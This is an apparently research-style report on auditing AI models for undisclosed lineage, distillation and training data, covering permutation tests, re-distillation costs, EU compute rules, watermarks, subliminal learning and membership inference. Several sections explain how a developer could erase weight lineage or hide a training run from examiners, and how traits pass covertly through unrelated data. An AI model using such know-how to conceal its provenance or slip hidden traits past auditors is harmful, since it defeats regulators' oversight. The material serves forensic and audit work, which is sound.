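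Distillation on generated text needs less access to the teacher, so a developer can do it with any online service that returns text. The student trains on the teacher's text with the ordinary loss, −ln q(y), where y is the token the teacher generated. If the teacher samples its tokens from its own probabilities, this loss equals the distillation loss with τ = 1 on average, but each position provides only one sample.

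Distillation on internal states compares vectors inside the two models:

loss = ‖h_T(x) − P h_S(x)‖²

Here h_T and h_S are the teacher's and student's vectors for the same input x, and P is a trainable matrix that converts between them if their lengths differ. Zhu and colleagues used a loss of this type, without P, to train their replacement feed-forward blocks. This kind of distillation requires the teacher's weights.

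### Why lineage tests find nothing

A student trained from its own random weights is independent by Zhu and colleagues' definition. It will also provably look independent on their exact permutation test, even though it learned everything from the teacher.

The test compares the teacher with copies of it whose hidden units are in a random order. Each copy produces the same output as the teacher, so it would have given the student the same training data. The teacher's training was also as likely to produce any of these copies as the original. The original order therefore has no special relation to the student, and the p-value is distributed as evenly as it is for two unrelated models. This holds whether the student is trained on the teacher's output probabilities or on its text.

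No such proof exists for the other weight-based tests, but there is good reason to expect the same result, because MDIR and AWM test for shared coordinates in the residual stream, and a student trained only on the teacher's outputs cannot learn the teacher's coordinates. Thakur and Khoury's results for distilled models are consistent with this.

An exception is a student that learns to reproduce the teacher's residual stream exactly. It acquires the teacher's coordinates, so MDIR or AWM might report a match even though the developer copied no weights. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect with the replacement blocks in their robust test. An examiner who finds such a match can still conclude that the developer had the teacher's weights.

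Distillation also doesn't hide the link to the teacher if the student starts from part of the teacher. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B is a pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, from a model family whose developers use distillation to restore quality after pruning. Zhu and colleagues traced its 16 blocks to blocks 1 to 15 and block 32 of the 8B model, each with a value below 10^−90. They also linked DistilGPT-2, a smaller imitation of GPT-2, to its teacher with a value of about 10^−63, presumably because its training started from some of GPT-2's layers. So when a developer admits to distillation, the examiner should ask which weights the student started from.

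### The cost for a 70-billion-weight model

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 operations. Suppose its developer re-distills it into a student of the same size on 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the original number. That fraction is an assumption, and the developer could use far more or far fewer tokens.

- Training the student takes 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^12) = 6.3×10^23 operations.
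- Running the teacher on the same tokens takes 2 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^12) = 2.1×10^23.

The total is 8.4×10^23, or about 13% of the original run. Using a student with 7 billion weights would reduce the total to 2.7×10^23, or 4%, and running the teacher would account for more than three-quarters of that.

Busbridge and colleagues offer a way to estimate what quality this buys. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted two formulas. For ordinary training on D tokens, the loss is

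S = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

For a student with N weights, distilled on D tokens from a teacher whose loss is T, it is

T + T^(−2.549) × [1 + (T/1.315S)^11.1]^(−47.0) × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

Everything after the first T is the student's shortfall. The expression in square brackets increases this shortfall as the teacher gets further ahead of what the student could have learned from ordinary text. This is the "capacity gap", in which a better teacher can, beyond some point, produce a worse student.

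For the 70-billion-weight teacher, the first formula gives a loss of 1.66. The table shows what the formulas predict for students of the same size.

| Tokens | Compute for re-distillation | Share of original run | Student's loss | Loss after ordinary training on the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion | 8.4×10^22 | 1.3% | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| 1.5 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 13% | 1.72 | 1.73 |
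| 15 trillion | 8.4×10^24 | 133% | 1.69 | 1.66 |

These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, to a model over five times larger than any tested and a teacher trained on about thirty times as many tokens. If they are roughly right, re-distilling with 13% of the original compute would produce a clearly weaker model. On average, the student would give the correct next token about 5% less probability than the teacher does. Ordinary training would reach the same loss with about 2.2 trillion tokens, or 15% of the tokens used to train the original model.

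At this budget, re-distillation has almost no advantage over ordinary training. Training on 2.2 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes 9.4×10^23 operations, only about a tenth more than the re-distillation. Busbridge and colleagues put their formulas' error at around 1%, which is as large as the predicted difference between the two models' losses. On 15 trillion tokens, the student would do worse than a model trained normally, as students did in the experiments once the token budget was large enough.

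Busbridge and colleagues cite Gemma, Minitron and Apple's AFM as models for which distillation during pretraining worked better in practice than ordinary training, but they also cite a 2024 paper that found the opposite. A developer who chooses better text might do better than the formula predicts.

The capability floor from the previous section is therefore most useful against a re-distillation that uses few tokens. At 150 billion tokens, the student's loss is about 0.10 lower than ordinary training would produce, a gap roughly five times the formulas' error. At 1.5 trillion, the examiner would see nothing unusual, because a developer could have trained such a model honestly on the declared number of tokens.

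The calculation assumes the teacher already exists. If a developer secretly trains one to distill it only once, the total for the 1.5-trillion-token case rises to 7.1×10^24, or 113% of the original run. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gave a better model when the compute budget also had to cover training the teacher. Re-distillation therefore makes most sense for someone who has obtained another company's weights or needs to hide a large run that has already happened.

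### Abilities that do not pass to the student

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of what a student model doesn't inherit from its teacher. Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability from a model. It usually only suppresses the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues used a model with 100 million weights, trained on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and a second model trained only on the English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both matched the English-only model almost perfectly. When they then trained both students and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps, the student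 that started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly. The student that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only model.

The two students behaved alike, but only one had hidden training on Korean. An examiner could use the same probe on a suspect model. If the model learns an ability unusually fast, and its declared data could not have taught it that ability, its weights probably contain traces of undeclared training. Re-distillation defeats this probe if the teacher's outputs no longer show the ability.

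Lee and colleagues got similar results with three existing, imperfect unlearning methods. They suppressed Korean in one model and multiplication and division in another, then distilled each into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. A student can learn whatever its teacher still shows, and the weakest result came from an arithmetic teacher that still answered 6.8% of the supposedly forgotten problems, compared with 1.3% for the best one.

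A full re-distillation is costly, so they also tried randomizing the weights only in part. The student starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the suppressed teacher's weights, N is random noise at the scale of a normal initialization, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. With β at 0.1, Lee and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 0.8. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute needed for the repair. For arithmetic, it became substantial only once α reached about 0.55.

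At the strongest setting, the student was as resistant as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. But Lee and colleagues appear to measure compute in training steps, and a step with a same-size teacher takes a third more operations than an ordinary one. In operations, the range is 80–107%, so most of the saving disappears.

A partly randomized student may lose hidden abilities and still be easy to trace. If the noise N is as large as the weights, then at α = 0.8 and β = 0.1 the student starts from 0.2θ + 0.08N, which has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the teacher. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, which doesn't change their direction. Even at α = 0.7 and β = 1, the similarity would be 0.39, and MDIR found strong matches in embeddings with more noise than that. Repair training would move the weights further, and Lee and colleagues did not run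 lineage tests on the repaired students, but a developer who wants to erase lineage can't rely on partial randomization.

The method was less successful on a real model. For Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 without noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. They then distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the distillation was too short to restore the model's quality, which takes far more compute than damaging it.

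### Whether the teacher's compute counts

A rule based on training compute has to specify whether a student's total includes the teacher's. The European Commission's general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which seems to include a teacher's training. But its 2025 guidelines explicitly exclude the training of parent models used in distillation, even if the parent is the same model. One reason may be that a developer who distills somebody else's model often doesn't know how much compute went into it.

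The guidelines treat other costs differently:

| Cost | Counted towards the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Training the student | yes |
| Training the teacher | no |
| Generating private synthetic text | yes, including text the developer discards |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic text | no |
| Training a model whose weights the student reuses | yes |

The Commission's list of examples doesn't include running a teacher to score existing text, but under the general principle developers should probably count it. The rule on discarded text can make a large difference. If the 70-billion-weight teacher generated 15 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating the text alone would take 2.1×10^24 operations, more than three times the amount needed to train the student.

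If the same model had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, its total would be 1.26×10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. A freshly initialized student distilled from it on 1.5 trillion tokens would have a total of 8.4×10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. If the student had instead started from a partly randomized copy of the teacher's weights, the developer would presumably have to count the teacher's training as well, which would put the total back above the threshold. The examiner's lineage tests matter legally because they can help show how the student was initialized.

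*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer who trains a teacher above the compute threshold, never puts it on the market and sells only a student below the threshold. According to the paper, whether this works depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models. In Europe, the rules might still cover the teacher, because the Commission's General FAQ also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service. Making a student for sale could arguably be such a process.

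The position may change because the guidelines are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and the Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models still applied in July. The student in this example is above it even without counting the teacher. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the upper threshold.

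### What the developer still has to explain

Re-distillation removes the evidence in the weights by adding another large training run. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips would take about 20 days to perform 8.4×10^23 operations at the speed the Commission assumes in its worked examples. Somebody has to supply the chips and electricity, and the run normally produces logs and intermediate copies of the weights. Reordering hidden units takes an ordinary computer minutes and can be done without leaving a record.

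An examiner working for the Commission's AI Office can ask for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, which also covers the energy used, according to the Commission's FAQ. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, so an examiner may have access to an open model's weights but no right to its documentation.

The documents should show what the student was trained on. If the training program used another model's probabilities as targets, the code must have loaded that model or read its stored predictions. If the student learned from generated text, the developer had to produce or obtain that text. A developer who leaves the teacher out of a false account must still explain the chips, electricity and data, and the student's behaviour may contradict that account.

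## Recognizing a student by its outputs

After re-distillation, any evidence of the teacher must come from the text the student writes or the probabilities it assigns. Researchers have mostly studied such evidence in existing models fine-tuned on a teacher's answers. Their results may not fully apply to a student trained from random weights.

### Names and wording habits

The crudest sign is that a model names another company when a user asks who made it. A student can learn this from answers in which the teacher names itself. But public web pages contain many conversations with chatbots, so a model can learn the name even if its developer never queried the teacher. A correct answer is also weak evidence that the model is not a student, because a developer can remove the teacher's name from the text before training. Nobody has published a false positive rate for this sign.

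Wording habits are harder to remove. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on text from five larger models and tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's output. Overall text similarity was almost useless, with an AUC of about 0.52. Checking which candidate teacher assigned the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable.

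A simple classifier based on grammar worked better. It used the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech ("the old cat slept" is determiner, adjective, noun, verb) and identified the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The method has no false positive rate because the classifier always picks one of the five candidates, even when none of them taught the model.

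### Comparing probabilities with an earlier model

Training on a teacher's answers should make those answers more probable to the student than they were before. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, give each candidate teacher the score

score = loss of an earlier model − loss of the suspect model

where both losses are averages per token on that teacher's answers. Suppose the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.80 on teacher A's answers and from 1.00 to 0.90 on teacher B's. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.10, so A is the likelier teacher, with a lead of 0.20.

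This method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students in the controlled experiments. Deciding whether any candidate taught the student is harder, because the top candidate's lead has to exceed a threshold set on other models. The test detected 13 of the 19 students. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list, the test produced no false positives with a threshold set on students of the same teachers, but 5 in 19 cases with a threshold set on students of other teachers. An examiner looking for an undeclared teacher may well have to use the second kind of threshold. Even no false positives in 19 cases is consistent with a false positive rate of 15%.

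The test also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. It identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from it, but accuracy fell to zero when the examiners had only R1's final answers.

A freshly initialized student has no earlier version of itself to serve as the reference, so the examiner has to use another model, and accuracy can depend on which one. For students of GPT-OSS-120B built on a Llama chat model, using the base version of the Llama model as the reference reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%. Rawat and colleagues found signs that DeepSeek-R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or from a preview of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but their reference was a much older DeepSeek model. They call the finding preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

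Another test checked for o1's habit of using unusual Unicode characters by measuring how much a model's loss rises when plain codes replace them. The rise was 0.057–0.073 for four students of o1 and at most 0.037 for nine control models. But three of the controls also showed a statistically significant rise, so relying on significance alone would have wrongly identified them as students of o1.

### Watermarks that pass to students

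A teacher's owner can plan ahead by putting a secret pattern in the teacher's output. In the main experiment of *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024), a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" at each position, and the teacher favours green tokens. A student trained on this text learns some of the same preferences.

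Researchers fine-tuned the original Llama 7B on text from Llama 2's chat version. When 5% of the training text was watermarked, a test using the student's weights gave a p-value below 10^−5, without access to the training texts. A test using only the student's text needed about 10%. The first test scored 225,000 tokens and counted the "green" ones, which the watermark favors. A model not trained on watermarked text would produce about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 205. About 880 more are enough for a p-value of 10^−5, an increase in the green share from 25% to 25.4%.

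To avoid excess false positives, the examiner must score each combination of tokens only once and ignore patterns that the model could have copied from the prompt. With these rules, innocent models had average p-values of 0.42 and 0.46, close to the expected 0.5. Without them, the text-only test gave innocent models p-values below 10^−30. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds that if the watermark does not act token by token, an innocent model that writes like the teacher can be wrongly flagged.

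Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, improved the text-only test:

1. Take a small separate model and compute the gradient that would make it more likely to write the suspect's answers.
2. Do the same for teacher answers watermarked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys.
3. Remove the directions that ordinary models have in common, then rank the keys by how well their gradients align with the suspect's.

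If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 1/1,000. The test works like Zhu and colleagues' permutation test, but with decoy keys instead of shuffled copies. Among 1,200 students, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% when the watermark depended on one previous token and 45% when it depended on three. The older text-only test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The new test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried the watermark. Further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text cut the detection rate to 1–2% at a false positive rate of 1%. A test using the weights and the student's actual training examples still detected 82–97%, so an examiner with the weights has a much better chance of recognizing a student, especially if the teacher's owner kept its logs.

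*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark designed for student models to learn. It favours green tokens to which a stand-in student already assigns high probability. At the same teacher accuracy on mathematics problems, it lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, which is still weak support for an accusation.

*How To Catch a Distilled Model* describes fine-tuning a teacher to carry a signature in its token probabilities. When any of 32 chosen hidden units is active, the probabilities of 256 tokens shift up or down in a secret pattern. In a test against 1,000 random patterns, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities passed the detection threshold, but a student trained only on text did not, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.035 from two versions of the test. The false positive rate is unknown because so few models were tested.

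### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student model through text unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their original experiment, in which they prompted a teacher to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too, although cats never appeared in the data.

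Their theorem applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights change by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight. A student that takes one small gradient step towards the new outputs changes its own weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of the two changes is

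Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If Δ was a gradient step that strengthened the teacher's preference for cats, the student's preference for cats will usually grow too.

A toy model shows why the starting weights must match. It has two trainable weights, both starting at 0, and two outputs, one for numbers and one for cats. Each output is the sum of the two weights, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient drawn at random.

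| | Number coefficients | Cat coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, and student with the same start | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Student with a different start | (1, −2) | (2, 2) |

Training the teacher to like cats moves its trainable weights to, say, (0.2, 0.1), which also raises its number output by 0.4. The first student matches that number by moving its weights in the direction (1, 2). Its cat output rises, because 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The second student matches the number by moving in the direction (1, −2), and its cat output falls, because 2 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −2. Over many random starts, the rises and falls would cancel out.

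The theorem covers only a small first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. The effect is also fragile in practice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in three open models when training could change all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that transfer was typically absent in that case, but could be strong when training was limited to small added matrices. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that even shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

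A freshly initialized student should therefore not inherit traits in this way. It can still learn preferences that the teacher's text expresses openly, and it should also be able to learn a watermark, because that pattern is in the text and doesn't depend on shared weights. If a suspect model picked up a teacher's trait from unrelated text, the examiner would have reason to think the two models shared starting weights and to run lineage tests. If it didn't pick up the trait, that would be only weak evidence against shared starting weights, since the effect often fails even between closely related models.

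### Three explanations for similar outputs

Two models may write alike because one was trained on the other's output, because both learned from web pages that contain model-written text, or because good models converge on similar answers.

A baseline of unrelated models helps to rule out convergence. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect's outputs resemble a candidate parent's more than unrelated models' outputs do. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of their accusations were correct, and they found 80–90% of the derived models. Those models were derived by fine-tuning and similar changes, so a student trained from a fresh initialization may be harder to detect.

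Shared data alone can make models look related, as in the TokenPrint comparison. The baseline therefore accounts for shared web data only if the unrelated models learned from similar web pages.

| Evidence | Distillation | Model-written web text | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's name | fits | fits | unlikely |
| Similar wording or answers | fits | fits | fits |
| Teacher's secret watermark | fits | fits if marked text was online | only by chance |
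| Familiarity with answers sent only to the developer's accounts | fits | unlikely | unlikely |

Distillation can't explain a resemblance that appears in a model trained before the teacher was available. If a large share of a model's training text was watermarked, that would be hard to explain as accidental collection from the web.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused developers of Chinese open-weight models of training on Claude's output in a statement titled *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Later papers citing it describe evidence about access to Claude. Rawat and colleagues mention request metadata, linked IP addresses and signs of shared infrastructure. Chang and colleagues mention queries spread across many accounts and resellers.

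The White House accusation in July also concerned access. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He said the Chinese company did this to develop its Kimi K3 model, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Bada (2026), in *Kimi a-t-il copié Anthropic ?*, objected that the evidence was still missing and that the accusation came from only one side.

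In October, DeepSeek and Moonshot faced similar allegations of copying the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the allegations rested largely on anonymous sources and statements from American AI companies, without public technical evidence.

Access records can show that somebody collected a teacher's answers, and perhaps who did, but not that a developer trained on them. Nothing in a finished model can prove that its developer never used a particular teacher, either. To answer the accusation convincingly, the developer would need records of where the training data came from.

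Outsiders would struggle to settle the Kimi K3 case with the tests above, partly because Fable's weights are not public. Its text probably carried no watermark when Moonshot was training K3, because Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced the feature only in August, to comply with EU law. AI companies have also begun to withhold their models' full reasoning, which Rawat and colleagues' test needs.

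If Anthropic kept the answers it sent to the suspect accounts, it could compare K3's loss on them with K3's loss on similar answers that it never sent to anyone, because Moonshot released K3's weights. Sander and colleagues found that, with open weights and the exact training texts, such a test can reach a p-value of 10^−30 even without a watermark. If K3's loss were clearly lower on the answers sent to those accounts, convergence could not explain the difference, and neither could web data unless somebody had published those answers.

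## Testing for training data through behaviour

The method suggested for Kimi K3 compares answers it may have trained on with similar answers it can't have seen. An examiner can use the same method to look for books, news archives or test questions that a developer left out of its declared data.

A behavioural test uses only a model's outputs, so function-preserving changes to the weights can't affect it, apart from small rounding differences that arise because adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits. The examiner doesn't have to match hidden units or know which changes are possible.

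A test that also changes the weights lacks this protection. One example is MoPe, which adds noise to the weights and measures how much the loss varies. Rescaling hidden units changes a model's sensitivity to noise, so it can change MoPe's result. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) compares MoPe with several output-only tests.

### Testing a single text

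Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues presented an early version for image and record classifiers, including some trained on hospital discharge data, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016).

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, but some texts are easy for any model to predict. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this with a set of calibration models, half trained with the text and half without it. As Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, the examiner fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that saw the text and another to the scores of the rest. The test statistic is

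Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

where s is the suspect model's score on the text, and p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at s.

Suppose the score is the loss. Models that saw the text have an average loss of 2.80 on it, the others average 3.00, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the suspect model's loss is 2.85, it is 0.5 standard deviations from the first average and 1.5 from the second, so Λ = e^(−0.125)/e^(−1.125) = e, or about 2.7. If the examiner initially gave the text a 10% chance of being in the training data, that probability rises only to 23%. About 7% of models that never saw the text would have a loss this low or lower.

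### Why early results misled

Several papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference on large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that these figures are unreliable because the earlier papers compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. The newer texts mention newer events, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting any trace of training.

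In 2024, Das, Zhang and Tramèr compared published membership inference attacks with "blind" baselines, which never query the model, and the baselines did better. An examiner can run the same control on any membership test by training a simple classifier on the texts alone. If the classifier can separate the supposed members from the non-members, the test's success on those texts is not evidence about the model.

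Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested these attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. The researchers give two reasons. Training made only a few passes over an enormous amount of text, and the boundary between text that was in the training data and text that was not is blurred. For example, a news report that was not in the training data may share most of its sentences with one that was.

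Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often flag close neighbours of a training example as members of the training set. A developer could discredit an examiner's accusation in court by showing how often the test fails on such neighbours.

### What stronger attacks achieve

The results might have been weak only because researchers used attacks that needed little compute. To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and ran LiRA with 128 calibration models. For models that saw each text once, with about 20 training tokens per weight, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to test.

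If the scores are roughly normal, an AUC of 0.699 means the two averages are only 0.74 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 in the example above. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen texts would then detect about 6% of the texts the model had trained on.

Training data is easier to detect when the model has seen it more than once. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much. For a 140-million-weight model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. However, large pretraining runs often use most of their text only once.

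Even the most confident verdicts were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-weight model, 287 had not been in its training data. Half of the tested texts had been in the training data, so the error rate would be higher for an examiner testing mostly texts that had not. Verdicts on individual texts could also change when only the random seed changed.

LiRA also requires far too much computation for a full-sized model. Training 128 copies of the 7-billion-weight model from the first section would take 1.1×10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only two forward passes and no extra training. It concentrates on the positions where the model predicts the wrong token, because the signal is stronger there.

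### Pooling many texts

A signal too weak for one text may be clear across thousands. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, conclude that membership inference does work on language models, but only with multiple documents. They build on dataset inference, which Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) proposed for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. A writer who suspects that a developer used their work takes the dispute to a trusted arbiter, who can see the model's probabilities. The procedure is:

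1. The writer supplies a suspect set, which the developer may have used, and a held-out set of the same kind of text, which the developer can't have used.
2. The arbiter runs several membership tests on every text in both sets.
3. Using half of each set, the arbiter finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the two.
4. The arbiter applies those weights to the remaining halves and tests whether their average scores differ.

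Suppose training shifts the combined score by only 0.05 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts on each side in the final step, the difference is 1.1 times its standard error (p = 0.13). With 10,000 on each side, it is 3.5 times its standard error (p = 0.0002).

A poorly chosen held-out set can therefore produce a false positive. If the held-out texts are harder to predict by 0.05 standard deviations because they cover different topics, a model that was never trained on the suspect texts will also produce a p-value of 0.0002. Adding more texts makes the error worse, and with 40,000 on each side the p-value falls to about 10^−12.

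This happened with blog posts in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025). Each post had its own topic and vocabulary, so the sets differed slightly, and even that small difference produced many false positives. The paper's remedy is to have a language model write the held-out texts, and then to correct for the remaining difference between real and synthetic text. The examiner trains one classifier on the texts alone and another that also sees the membership scores. Only the improvement from adding the scores counts as evidence.

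The correction seems to need a lot of text. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), the method gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases on benchmark-sized collections, mostly because it missed data that the models had trained on. The text-only classifier had an AUC above 0.78, so the membership scores could add little. The text-only AUC for web pages fell to 0.548 when the text generator had learned from a nearly complete large collection.

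Some tests need only the text a model writes. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents one that fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts. Another, in *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025), used a p-value threshold of 0.1, which is far too lenient for a serious accusation. It wrongly flagged one collection for each of two small GPT-Neo models, but none for a 20-billion-weight model.

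### Whether anyone can know the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that most of these tests can't support an accusation because an examiner has no practical way to measure their false positive rate, the probability that a test would flag the model if its developer had left the text out. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the text, which is too expensive and usually impossible without the developer's data and code.

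An examiner can't reliably estimate a test's false positive rate by trying it on other unseen texts. In one example, half of the models that never saw a certain text have a loss of 0 on it and the rest have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. An examiner who treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training would wrongly accuse half of all innocent developers. But the test would produce no false positives on the other texts, so its false positive rate would appear to be zero.

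Choosing texts carefully helps only in special cases. Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from the month before OpenLLaMA's training cutoff with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart. This keeps differences in date from distorting the comparison, but it can only test papers from around the cutoff. If the developer had downloaded its papers a year earlier, neither set would be in the training data, and the test would find nothing.

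An author's unpublished drafts are a flawed held-out set, because the final version is usually more polished and because publication changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never been trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because the name would appear in its training data through reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia.

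The objection is convincing for disputes over published work. It doesn't apply if someone makes a random choice before training and that choice can affect the model only through the data in question. The examiner can then calculate how a model that wasn't trained on that data would behave, and doesn't need to train one to find out. Such choices include a watermark's secret key, a random string and a random training order.

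### Planted random strings

Before publishing an article, its owner can draw a string at random from a large set and hide it in the web page's code, where a program collecting text will find it but readers won't. Later, the examiner ranks the real string against the unused ones by the suspect model's loss. If the model never trained on the string, every rank is equally likely, so

false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

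where |X| is the number of possible strings and the test accuses the developer only if the real one ranks among the top k. If the real string has the lowest loss of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

A model may barely learn a string it sees once, so an owner can plant a different string in each of many articles. The probability that 20 strings would all rank in the top half of their sets by chance is 2^−20, about one in a million.

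The bound fails if people start repeating the string elsewhere, so the string should look meaningless. A developer who strips code from web pages before training will probably remove the string too, so a negative result doesn't show that the developer left the articles out. The method also can't help with texts that are already online without a string.

### The order of the training data

Developers normally shuffle their training data, which provides a random choice that the data's owners didn't have to plan. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues use this random order in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Later examples partly overwrite earlier ones, so a model should assign slightly higher probabilities to texts it saw late in training. The examiner samples the reference model's training texts, measures the suspect model's log-probability for each, and computes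 the rank correlation between those log-probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order.

If the suspect is independent of that order, the correlation should be close to zero, whatever the texts are about. The measured correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes even a tiny correlation significant. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 10^−23. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities removes much of the variation caused by some texts being easier to predict than others, and cuts the queries needed by about a factor of ten.

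The test worked on most fine-tuned models. Of 29 derived from Pythia models, 25 had p-values of at most 10^−8. Three of the other four had p-values above 10^−5. Fine-tuning had badly damaged these three, raising their loss on the original data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. All 12 models derived from OLMo had p-values below 10^−4. Six models trained on neither of the two Pythia orders all had p-values above 0.1.

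The signal also survived long further training:

| Model | Further training | Tokens queried | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 70,000 steps, as many as before | 2.6 million | 2×10^−66 |
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million | below 10^−10 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million | below 10^−4 |

In one case the test exposed a false declaration about training data, probably because someone had mislabelled a file by mistake. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. The test found no correlation between the model's behaviour and the order of that version (p = 0.91), but a clear correlation with the order of the ordinary Pile (p = 10^−60).

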